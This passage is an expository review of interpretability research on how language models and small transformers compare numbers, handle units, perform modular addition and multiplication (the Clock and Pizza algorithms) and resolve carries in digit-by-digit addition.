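Neither study varied these factors one at a time. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) comes closer by fine-tuning a model to arrange its character counts in a chosen shape. The line-breaking error was 7.3 characters for a helix and 8.4 for an evenly spaced straight line. The helix's advantage was modest, given that fine-tuning on line-breaking itself gave an error of 4.6.

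The same study removed the subspace containing the helix. This had little effect within the normal range of line widths, but errors increased for wider lines. The model may therefore depend on this representation mainly for large counts. But the removed subspace also included a straight axis for the count, so the result can't separate the helix's contribution from the axis's.

### Numbers in different notations

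Models that compare ordinary numerals perfectly can fail when the two numbers are written in different notations. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered between 50% and 70% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Linear classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors at the end of the prompt picked the larger number in 93.5% to 98.9% of cases.

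Some errors come from the order of the numbers rather than their size. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number, which was also the correct answer in the single example in their prompt. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in that example, Llama 2 always chose the first. More examples reduced this bias, but even with five, the open models performed close to chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7%.

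A linear classifier might make the comparison itself, so these results don't establish that the models have made it and can't report it. If a vector holds the logarithms of both numbers along different directions, as Qwen's plane does, the classifier only has to subtract one from the other. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation for four of the seven models, where the classifier was much more reliable on close numbers than comparing two separately predicted magnitudes or predicting the ratio directly. Those four models probably do compare the numbers internally. For the other three, subtraction by the classifier could still explain its results.

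The classifiers also had 8,000 labelled training examples, while the models had one example in the prompt. Fine-tuning the models on the same training set raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, close to the classifiers' 96.4%. Much of the original gap in accuracy may therefore come from the models' lack of training on this question format.

Yuchi and colleagues then added a second training objective, which rewarded the models for making the comparison easy to read from a late layer. Average accuracy rose further to 94.8%, although one of the seven models got slightly worse. This suggests that better internal comparisons can lead to better answers. But the researchers did not intervene on the vectors while a model was answering, so the experiment doesn't show how the model uses them.

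### Quantities with units

With units, the larger numeral can belong to the smaller quantity. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numerals and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the sizes of the units in metres, the correct answer depends on the sign of

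$$M = \underbrace{(\log r_1 - \log r_2)}_{\text{number difference}} + \underbrace{(\log s_1 - \log s_2)}_{\text{unit difference}}$$

With base-10 logarithms, the number difference is 1.96, which favours 110 cm, and the unit difference is −2, which favours 1.2 m. Their sum, the margin $M$, is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

Qwen3-4B-Base made no errors when one length was 10 to 100 times the other, but its accuracy was between 75% and 79% when the lengths differed by a factor of less than about 1.6. The other models also did worse on close quantities.

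To find out what determines the answers, Sasaki and colleagues built surrogate models, which are simple regressions that predict how strongly a language model prefers one answer over the other. They measured this preference as the difference in average log-probability. The table gives the regressions' $R^2$ for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close pairs" have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

| Information given to the surrogate | $R^2$, all pairs | $R^2$, close pairs |
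|---|---|---|
| The exact margin $M$ | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which numeral and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Number and unit differences in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |

When Qwen compares two lengths, knowing only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger predicts its preference better than knowing the exact answer. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the model combines these two rough cues instead of converting both lengths to the same unit.

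The high figure for close pairs may overstate the evidence for rough cues. The task allows both lengths to have the same unit, as in 5.1 m and 5.0 m. Comparing the numerals is then enough, and a model can be confident even though the margin is close to zero. Such pairs would favour the cue-based surrogates without showing how the model handles conflicting units. The linear form also disadvantages the exact margin, because a model's preference need not grow in proportion to it. With small neural networks as surrogates, the margin's $R^2$ on close pairs rose to 0.356, still well below the 0.736 for the two differences.

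Sasaki and colleagues ran a causal test using DAS at the last token of the second unit. They replaced the number difference with one from another prompt and the unit difference with one from a third. For example, if the new number difference is 2 and the new unit difference is −3, the sum is −1 and the model should choose the second length. In Qwen3-4B-Base, these swaps gave the predicted answer in 88% to 96% of cases across four layers and three training runs. When they used random rotations or exchanged the two subspaces, the results were close to the 50% expected by chance.

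Subspaces for the two complete lengths on a common scale also worked, but less well. On matched prompts, they averaged 80.8% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the separate differences. This is stronger evidence that the models handle numbers and units separately than that the cues are rough, because the predicted answers came from the exact differences. The subspaces were also large, with 512 dimensions per variable, compared with the single directions in Hindupur and colleagues' study. Sasaki and colleagues accept that the models may also do some exact conversion.

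A version of Qwen3-4B trained to write out its reasoning often did convert the lengths to the same unit before comparing them. Given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, for example, it rewrote the first length as 45.97 mm.

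## Modular addition in small transformers

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face. The value of $a + b \bmod p$ is the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by $p$, so 10 + 3 mod 12 is 1. Small transformers trained only on this task are the standard toy case for studying how neural networks do arithmetic. In some of them, researchers can write down a formula for what almost every MLP neuron contributes to the answer, which nobody can do for GPT-2 or Qwen.

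In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four heads and 512 MLP neurons on addition modulo $p = 113$. The prompt has three tokens, $a$, $b$ and "=", and the network predicts the answer at the "=". The researchers can run the network on all 12,769 possible pairs. They trained it on only 30% of them, so testing it on the rest shows whether it has merely memorised its answers.

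These networks are also known for grokking, a long delay between fitting the training examples and getting new ones right. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. Nanda and colleagues' network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data but did badly on other pairs until around pass 10,000. The general mechanism was forming in between. When the researchers kept only the parts of the logits that the finished network relies on, performance began to improve well before pass 10,000. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised answers, because the general mechanism works with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a competition between two circuits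 and notes that the explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising.

### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, for a few whole-number frequencies $k$. For each frequency, a number is an angle, and adding numbers means adding angles. The wrap-around needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the same point. Write $u$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $v$ for the angle $w_k b$. The network gets the cosine and sine of the summed angle from products:

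$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$

$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u \cos v + \cos u \sin v$$

It then scores each possible answer $c$ by how close its angle is to that of the sum:

$$\mathrm{logit}_c = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

with a positive weight $\alpha_k$ for each frequency. This last step is linear, because each cosine equals $\cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c$, and the factors that depend on $c$ are fixed weights.

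With $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, the answer is 2. For $k = 1$, one step is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The products give a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and a sine of 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97 (after rounding), so the angle is 103 degrees, or two steps. The table shows the score of each answer for $k = 1$, for $k = 2$ and for both together.

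| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer, but adding them increases the lead over the runner-up from 0.38 to 1.60. With $p = 113$, a single frequency is much less reliable. For $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct one, but for $k = 35$ it scores −0.990. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of five cosines of this form explained 95% of the variation in its logits.

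### What attention and the MLP each contribute

The formulas need products such as $\cos w_k a \cos w_k b$, and a head can form one if its attention weights depend on the numbers. At the "=", the heads pay almost no attention to the "=" itself, so a head gives weight $A$ to $a$ and $1 - A$ to $b$. Write $x$ for $\cos w_k a$ and $y$ for $\cos w_k b$. Up to a shift in the angles, Nanda and colleagues found weights close to $A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma(x - y)$ for some constant $\gamma$. If the head copies $x$ from one position and $y$ from the other, its output is

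$$Ax + (1-A)y = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y) + \gamma(x-y)^2$$

and the square contains the product $xy$.

Two of the four heads work this way, one for $k = 35$ and one for $k = 52$. The other two have opposite attention patterns but copy nearly the same vectors, so the varying parts of their weights cancel and their combined output is a plain sum for all five frequencies. The MLP must therefore form the products for at least three of the five.

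The researchers' ablations fit this division of labour. An even guess among the 113 answers has a loss of 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the heads' output | 24.3 |
| Remove the path that bypasses the MLP | $9.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only ten directions of MLP activity | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the path around the MLP doesn't change accuracy, so the heads affect the answer almost entirely through the MLP. The ten directions feed the cosine and sine for each of the five frequencies into the logits. The cosine or sine of the summed angle explains 93% to 98% of the variation in activity along these directions. The MLP's activations therefore contain the angle of $a + b$, and the network's answers depend on it.

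To test whether the network needs attention to multiply, we can hold the attention weights constant. Removing the heads can't answer this question, since the network would fail regardless without them to bring the numbers to the last position.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo $p = 59$ with constant attention, so every head gives $a$ and $b$ equal weight whatever their values. Only the MLP can then process them nonlinearly. These networks still learned the task, but by a different method, which the researchers call the Pizza algorithm. They gave the name "Clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found.

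Equal attention averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at

$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint's direction gives half the angle of the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference $a - b$. For 5 and 4 with $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the midpoint is at 231 degrees and 0.90 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 463 degrees, which is equivalent to 103 degrees, the angle of 2. The midpoint for 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, is exactly opposite at 51 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 103. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the pizza.

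The MLP therefore has to double an angle. Absolute values are enough for this, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons with opposite input vectors add up to an absolute value. The resulting logits are

$$\mathrm{logit}_c \approx \sum_k \beta_k \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

with positive weights $\beta_k$. The extra factor is the algorithm's weakness. The numbers 3 and 6 also add up to 2 mod 7, but they are almost opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, so the right answer gets a much weaker score. If two numbers are exactly opposite, as 1 and 7 are on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre and has no direction at all. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

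### Tests that tell Clock from Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with constant attention and one with ordinary, learned attention.

| Measure | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the embedding of $a$ affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the embedding of $b$. The effects are the same in the Pizza algorithm because the logit depends only on the average of the two embeddings. The Clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings together, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

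Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low for Pizza, where the difference largely determines the logit. Zhong and colleagues treat values below about 0.4 as typical of Pizza.

Circle isolation keeps only the directions of one or more circles in the embeddings. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99% of the variation in the isolated logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

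The researchers then mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention grew, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Clock and Pizza aren't the only solutions. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings, and some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

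### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Neither of these studies explained how the MLP of a trained network turns its inputs into outputs. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the network on every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derived the doubling from the neurons' weights, again for a network with constant attention and $p = 59$.

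Almost every neuron responds to one frequency. Let $r$ be the midpoint's distance from the centre for that frequency and $s$ its direction. A neuron with phase $\phi$ activates most when the midpoint lies in direction $\phi$. Its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(r\cos(s - \phi))$, up to a constant, and its weight for answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(w_k c - 2\phi)$. The output phase is twice the input phase, which doubles the angle $s$. In the main network, this relation between the phases held with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

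The phases are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. The sum over neurons is then close to an integral, with each neuron contributing one rectangle to the area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(r\cos(s-\phi)\big)\cos(w_k c - 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\,r\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

A ReLU neuron's output has a kink, unlike the smooth cosine on the right, but the unwanted parts cancel when neurons with all phases contribute. With just eight neurons, whose phases are 45 degrees apart, the rectangles for 5 + 4 mod 7 and the answer 2 add up to 0.633, close to the exact integral of 0.601. Zhong and colleagues' construction from absolute values consists of these same eight neurons, so it is a coarse version of the integral.

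In the trained network, which has 512 neurons and four main frequencies, the sum was off by 3% to 5% on average. Yip and colleagues also proved, without running the network on every input, that the error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The bound is loose, but it shows that the explanation can be used to bound the error on untested inputs. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. The integral's error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks.

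Although the network had constant attention, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in its full logits, while the Pizza formula explained only 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a small additional wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to $-\cos w_k(a-b)$ to the Pizza formula's extra factor. Without that term, the factor is roughly $0.64 + 0.42\cos w_k(a-b)$, so the new term can cancel most of its variation. The logits then hardly depend on $a - b$, as in a Clock, so the two mechanisms can't always be distinguished from the output alone.

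It is less clear why training produces neurons with a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights, which give one frequency an early advantage. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) instead derives the dominant frequencies from statistics of the training data. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone can fail to settle on one frequency.

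### Are Clock and Pizza the same algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both implement an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

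A prime $p$ has no smaller factors to take remainders by, but each frequency still narrows down the answer. In the table for 5 + 4 mod 7, the highest scores for $k = 1$ go to 1, 2 and 3, and the highest for $k = 2$ go to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues use the term "approximate coset" for a group like these, whose members lie close together on the circle for one frequency.

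They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula guarantees at least a 50% chance that four randomly chosen frequencies will score the right answer above all others by a tenth of the maximum score. Trained networks of many sizes followed the logarithmic pattern. With a modulus of 66, networks also preferred frequencies that divide 66, which give exact remainders; a wave with $k = 11$, for example, depends only on the remainder after division by 6. But these networks often learned just one such frequency, and its neurons behaved much like those for other frequencies.

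This account unifies what the frequencies contribute to the answer, but it doesn't settle whether attention or the MLP forms the products, the original difference between Clock and Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) address this question in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* by examining the shape that all the input pairs form when they reach the MLP. The pairs would lie on a circle if attention had already added the angles, or fill a disc if it had only averaged the points.

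The researchers trained 703 networks of each of four types. Networks with learned attention mostly produced discs, like those with constant attention. A Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published also produced a disc, with two dimensions capturing over 99% of the variation for one frequency. Only networks that had no attention and received the two embeddings concatenated rather than added formed a torus instead. The researchers conclude that the pure Clock does not occur in practice.

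Their mathematical argument for this conclusion assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, which already rules out multiplication by attention. The evidence therefore has to come from the measurements, which are mixed. Some neurons in networks with learned attention also receive a wave in $a + b$, so attention does some multiplying, which agrees with the two multiplying heads in Nanda and colleagues' network. Gradient symmetricity still separated the two kinds of attention better than distance irrelevance did, though neither measure always told them apart.

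The two 2025 papers share their lead authors, so they don't independently confirm each other. The earlier one treats Clock and Pizza as two implementations of one algorithm, while the later one denies that the Clock exists in its pure form. Both find that the first MLP layer mostly receives sums of waves. Nanda and colleagues described the neurons with products of waves, which is consistent with this finding because they measured activations after the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to a sum creates products. So in most of these networks, attention mainly adds the embeddings and the MLP does most of the multiplying. Nanda and colleagues' setup may produce networks closer to the Clock. They trained on 30% of the pairs, while the geometry study trained on 90% with a far smaller penalty on large weights.

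### Modular multiplication

For a prime modulus, relabelling the nonzero numbers turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except 0: $3^0 = 1$, $3^1 = 3$, $3^2 = 2$, $3^3 = 6$, $3^4 = 4$ and $3^5 = 5$. The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying 5 by 4 then means adding their logarithms, 5 and 4, and taking the remainder on division by 6. This gives 3, and $3^3$ is 6, which equals 20 mod 7.

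Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found this structure in a transformer trained on multiplication mod 113, with the same design and training as Nanda and colleagues' network. Earlier studies had reported that networks trained on multiplication use all frequencies, which would make their method quite unlike the one for addition. Nguyen saw the same thing with the numbers in their usual order. When he sorted them by discrete logarithm, four frequencies stood out, and the number of neurons responding mainly to one frequency rose from 0 to 496 of 512.

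The four frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Logarithms mod 113 wrap around at 112, and three of these frequencies divide 112. Frequency 56 only distinguishes even logarithms from odd ones. This fits the preference for exact remainders that McCracken and colleagues found with the modulus 66, though one network is weak evidence. Nguyen reports the same mechanism for ten primes and in about 80% of training runs with 113. The evidence consists of patterns in weights and activations, without ablation or patching, so it supports the representation more strongly than the later steps of the mechanism.

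Composite moduli are harder because multiplication can destroy information. Modulo 15, both 4 · 3 and 14 · 3 are 12, so nothing can undo multiplication by 3. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, mainly with the modulus 165. They group numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 15, one such group is 3, 6, 9 and 12. In this group, 6 acts like 1, because multiplying any member by 6 leaves it unchanged. Every member also has a local inverse, which multiplies with it to give 6. The local inverse of 12 is 3, since 12 · 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15.

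Chen and colleagues propose that the network first determines which group the product belongs to and then uses waves specific to that group to score the answers. In every group that was large enough to analyse, a few frequencies accounted for over 94% of the embeddings' variation. The heads' attention also depended on the groups, so attention may help select the group as well as carry the numbers. The method works for moduli that aren't divisible by any square number above 1. It doesn't work modulo 4, for example, because 2 forms a group by itself but 2 · 2 is 0, which is outside the group.

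### Looking up variables, then adding

In all of these tasks, the numbers to combine are in fixed positions. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to find the numbers before adding them. A typical problem is "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?", with addition mod 59, and the answer is 36.

The lookup is a variant of the induction circuit. In the first layer, the position of each assigned number picks up the name of its variable, and the "=" picks up the two terms of the sum. In the second layer, the head at the "=" attends to the numbers whose variable names match those terms. It adds their vectors to the residual stream, and the MLP turns the result into the answer. Linear probes could predict the network's answer from activations after the MLP but not before it.

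The MLP receives nearly the same vector whether the prompt contains the numbers directly or through variables. This vector is close to the sum of the head's outputs for the two numbers. When Exoo and colleagues fed such sums into the MLP without the rest of the network, the MLP gave the right answer for 99.94% of pairs. Each neuron's input was again the sum of two waves, one for each number. Attention therefore retrieves the numbers, and the MLP does the nonlinear part of the addition.

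The full network also got 99.6% of problems right when a variable appeared on a side of the plus sign where it had never been in training, and 99.4% when the pair of numbers was new. Both kinds of problem use the same MLP, but this is less surprising because the researchers had removed the first layer's MLP, leaving only one. The order of learning is more informative, because the network was almost perfect at adding plain numbers while it was still learning to look up variables. The lookup therefore developed as a way to supply numbers to an adder that already worked.

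## Adding digit by digit and carrying

Ordinary addition adds each column of digits modulo 10 and carries 1 to the column on its left when the sum is 10 or more. A network that handles numbers digit by digit therefore has to compare each column's sum with 10 as well as add the digits.

### A carry is a comparison

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two digits in column $i$, counting from 0 at the units, and $c_i$ the carry that enters the column. The answer digit $s_i$ and the next carry are

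$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i + b_i + c_i \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $c_0 = 0$. The incoming carry is at most 1, so it affects the outgoing one only when the two digits sum to exactly 9. Digits that sum to 8 or less never produce a carry, and digits that sum to 10 or more always do. A column of 9 passes on whatever arrives from its right.

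In 445 + 557, the units sum to 12, which gives a 2 and a carry. The tens sum to 9, and the carry makes 10, which gives a 0 and another carry. The same happens in the hundreds, so the answer is 1002. In 445 + 554, the units sum to only 9, so there is no carry and the answer is 999. Whether the answer begins with a 1 therefore depends on the units in these sums.

Working out such a cascade amounts to comparing two whole numbers. The sum 445 + 557 reaches 1000 because 557 is larger than 999 − 445 = 554. Comparing 557 with 554 digit by digit from the left gives ties in the two columns where the digits of 445 and 557 sum to 9, and then 7 against 4.

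People avoid the problem by adding the units first. A language model normally writes the highest digit first, so it has to work out any cascade of carries that reaches that digit before it writes anything.

### The circuit in a one-layer model

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a transformer with one layer and three heads to add five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. The model was trained on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible problems, so it can't have memorised the answers.

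At the position where the model predicts an answer digit, each of the three heads attends to the two digits of a different column, and the three columns are adjacent. For the next answer digit, all three heads move one column to the right. Removing all the heads at one position mostly caused errors in just one answer digit, so the model computes the digits largely separately.

The table shows what the model needs for the thousands digit, using 00445 + 00557 as the example.

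| Column | What matters | Possible values | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | sum modulo 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 8 or less, exactly 9, or 10 or more | 3 | exactly 9 |
| Tens | 10 or more, or not | 2 | not (it is 9) |

The MLP has to turn each of these 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations into an answer digit. Quirke and Barez propose that it memorises all 60. The layer is large enough for that, but they did not test the idea.

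They attribute the tests for 9 and 10 to the heads, which is doubtful. Unless a head's attention weights change with the digits, its output can't jump when the digits' sum goes from 9 to 10, so the MLP must apply the thresholds.

The ablations support the idea that the heads divide the work by column. Removing the head that attends to the answer digit's own column raised the average loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. Removing either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08, which is consistent with those heads mainly handling carries.

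The example also shows why cascades fail. The carry starts in the units, but the heads that supply the thousands digit reach no further than the tens. They pick up two columns that sum to 9 and no carry, so Quirke and Barez's pseudocode gives 000002 instead of 001002. A later paper by the same researchers and a colleague reports that the one-layer model answers 0901 for 555 + 446, a sum with the same pattern. Counting from the right, the model's first error is in the hundreds, while the pseudocode's would be in the thousands, so the real model may handle columns that sum to 9 less well than the published description suggests.

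### Deeper models that resolve cascades

Adding more heads or training more on cascades did not fix the one-layer model, but adding a second layer did. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small models on addition, subtraction or both. They made 60% of the training problems deliberately hard, for example by forcing columns to sum to 9. Of these models, 29 made fewer than ten errors on a million test questions.

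| Model | Addition errors per million | Subtraction errors per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 digits, one layer | 12,621 | not trained |
| 5 digits, two layers | 0 | not trained |
| 10 digits, two layers | 0 | not trained |
| 14 digits, two layers | 199 | not trained |
| 10 digits, two layers | not trained | 6,672 |
| 10 digits, three layers | 2 | 295 |

The algorithm derived from these models gives each column one of three states: 0 for no carry, 1 for a carry, and U for uncertain if the digits sum to 9. An uncertain column takes the state of the column to its right. In 445 + 557, the states from the left are U, U and 1. The first two combine to U, and combining that with the 1 gives 1, so the answer begins with a 1. The units column can't be uncertain because it receives no carry, so every chain of uncertain columns resolves to 0 or 1.

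In principle, the models could resolve every carry by the "=" token. They compute each column's own carry early, but linear probes find the resolved carry only around the positions where the model produces the answer digits. The delay was two tokens in models for five- and six-digit addition and three tokens in models for eight-digit addition.

Subtraction has the same structure, and its comparison is easier to see. A column needs to borrow if the upper digit is smaller than the lower one, doesn't if it is larger, and is uncertain if they are equal. In 325 − 329, the hundreds and tens are uncertain and the units need to borrow, so the borrow passes through to the leftmost column. The second number is therefore larger and the answer is negative, so the model has to subtract the upper digit from the lower one in each column, instead of the reverse.

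Models that learned both addition and subtraction used many of the same components for each. One such model started from the weights of an addition model, which supplied 48 useful heads and MLPs, counting a component once for each token position where it was useful. After training, the model used 42 of these for addition and 40 for subtraction with a positive answer.

### How the deeper circuit was tested

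Quirke and colleagues ran an automated search for components that attend to the right digits, sit at a possible position and affect the expected answers when ablated. In all 27 accurate models that could add, the search found every part of the algorithm, though the heads that carried out each part varied between models. The search only looks for components that fit the algorithm, so it can't rule out a different account of the same models.

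Patching experiments in four of the models give stronger evidence. Patches that changed only the deciding carry flipped only the answer digit it affects, and patches that left the carry unchanged did not. Several attention heads deliver the carry, and no single one is necessary. The response to the carry is a sharp step, which the researchers located in the last-layer MLPs of the models that add and subtract.

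They also tested whether the circuit was sufficient. In a five-digit addition model, they kept 48 of 152 components and mean-ablated the rest. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, or 62% when they replaced the ablated components' activations with activations from other problems instead of means. It retained none with random sets of 48 components, but this is a weak comparison because a random set will almost always lack something essential.

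For subtraction in a six-digit mixed model, the circuit initially kept only about half of the accuracy, and even less when the answer was negative. The search had missed a group of heads that deliver the borrow, because removing any one of them did little harm. Adding about ten components raised this to at least 94%.

### Writing the answer backwards

A model that writes the units first has a much easier task. For 445 + 557 it writes 2, 0, 0, 1, and it never needs to use anything further than one column back. It can recover the carry from the digit it has just written. If a column's digits sum to 9, an answer digit of 0 means that a carry came in and went on, and a 9 means that there was no carry, according to *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026).

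In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), reversing the answer's digits greatly improved accuracy. Accuracy rose sharply somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 training examples with the reversed order, whereas it levelled off slightly above 85% with the normal order, even with 10,000 examples.

This advantage does not hold in every setting. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers of up to three digits, using a million examples. The models learned faster with the digits in normal order. The two results don't contradict each other, because adding four numbers can produce a carry of up to 3 and the training set was a hundred times larger. But a format that simplifies the algorithm doesn't necessarily make it easier to learn.

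### Which digits a model learns first

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. They learned the digits in this sequence whether the output order was normal or reversed, although the reversed order should favour learning the units first.

The researchers attribute this to how well single input digits predict digits of the sum. A larger hundreds digit in an input makes a larger thousands digit in the sum more likely, so the model has a simple correlation to learn. But the units digit of the sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, whatever the units digit of the first number is. A correlation appears only once the carry is known. If the units column produces no carry and one of its digits is an 8, the sum must end in 8 or 9. A model that has learned the higher digits already has a use for that carry,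 which may be how it comes to learn the lower ones.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced one digit of every training answer with a random one. These are the results for the reversed order:

| Randomised digit | Effect on the other digits |
|---|---|
| Thousands | the model learned none of them |
| Hundreds | tens wrong in over 20% of cases, units not learned |
| Tens | the model learned them all |
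| Units | the model learned them all |

The lower digits also stayed at chance when the answers were correct and training ignored errors in the thousands digit, so noisy training signals are not the main cause. In the reversed order, the model writes the thousands digit last, so it can't use that digit as an input for the lower ones either. Learning to produce the thousands digit must build something inside the network that the model needs to compute the other digits, presumably a representation of the carries, though the study did not look for the components involved.

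The dependence was weaker with the normal order. A model with random hundreds digits still learned the tens and units, but took about five times as long. The sequence in which models learn the digits also varies with the task. Models multiplying a long number by a single digit learned from both ends towards the middle.

### How far ahead language models look

Pretrained language models rarely get training data designed to teach cascading carries. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that these models look only one column ahead for a carry and guess when that column sums to 9. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens sum to 9, so a model that can't use the units has to guess between 3 and 4 for the first digit.

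Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, fit this description well. They got the first digit wrong mainly when the tens digits summed to 9, whether or not a carry arrived from the units. While they produced the first digit, linear probes predicted the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time. Llama 3 8B writes three digits per token, but it showed the same limit on six-digit sums. It handled a carry from the first column of the next token but often failed when the carry started one column further right.

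Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get 97.4% of first digits right, and the two models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. The predicted figure is too high, because the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Two random digits sum to 9 in 10% of cases, so guessing in those cases would give an overall accuracy of about 95%. Three of the four measured scores are clearly higher, which suggests that the models do somewhat better than guess.

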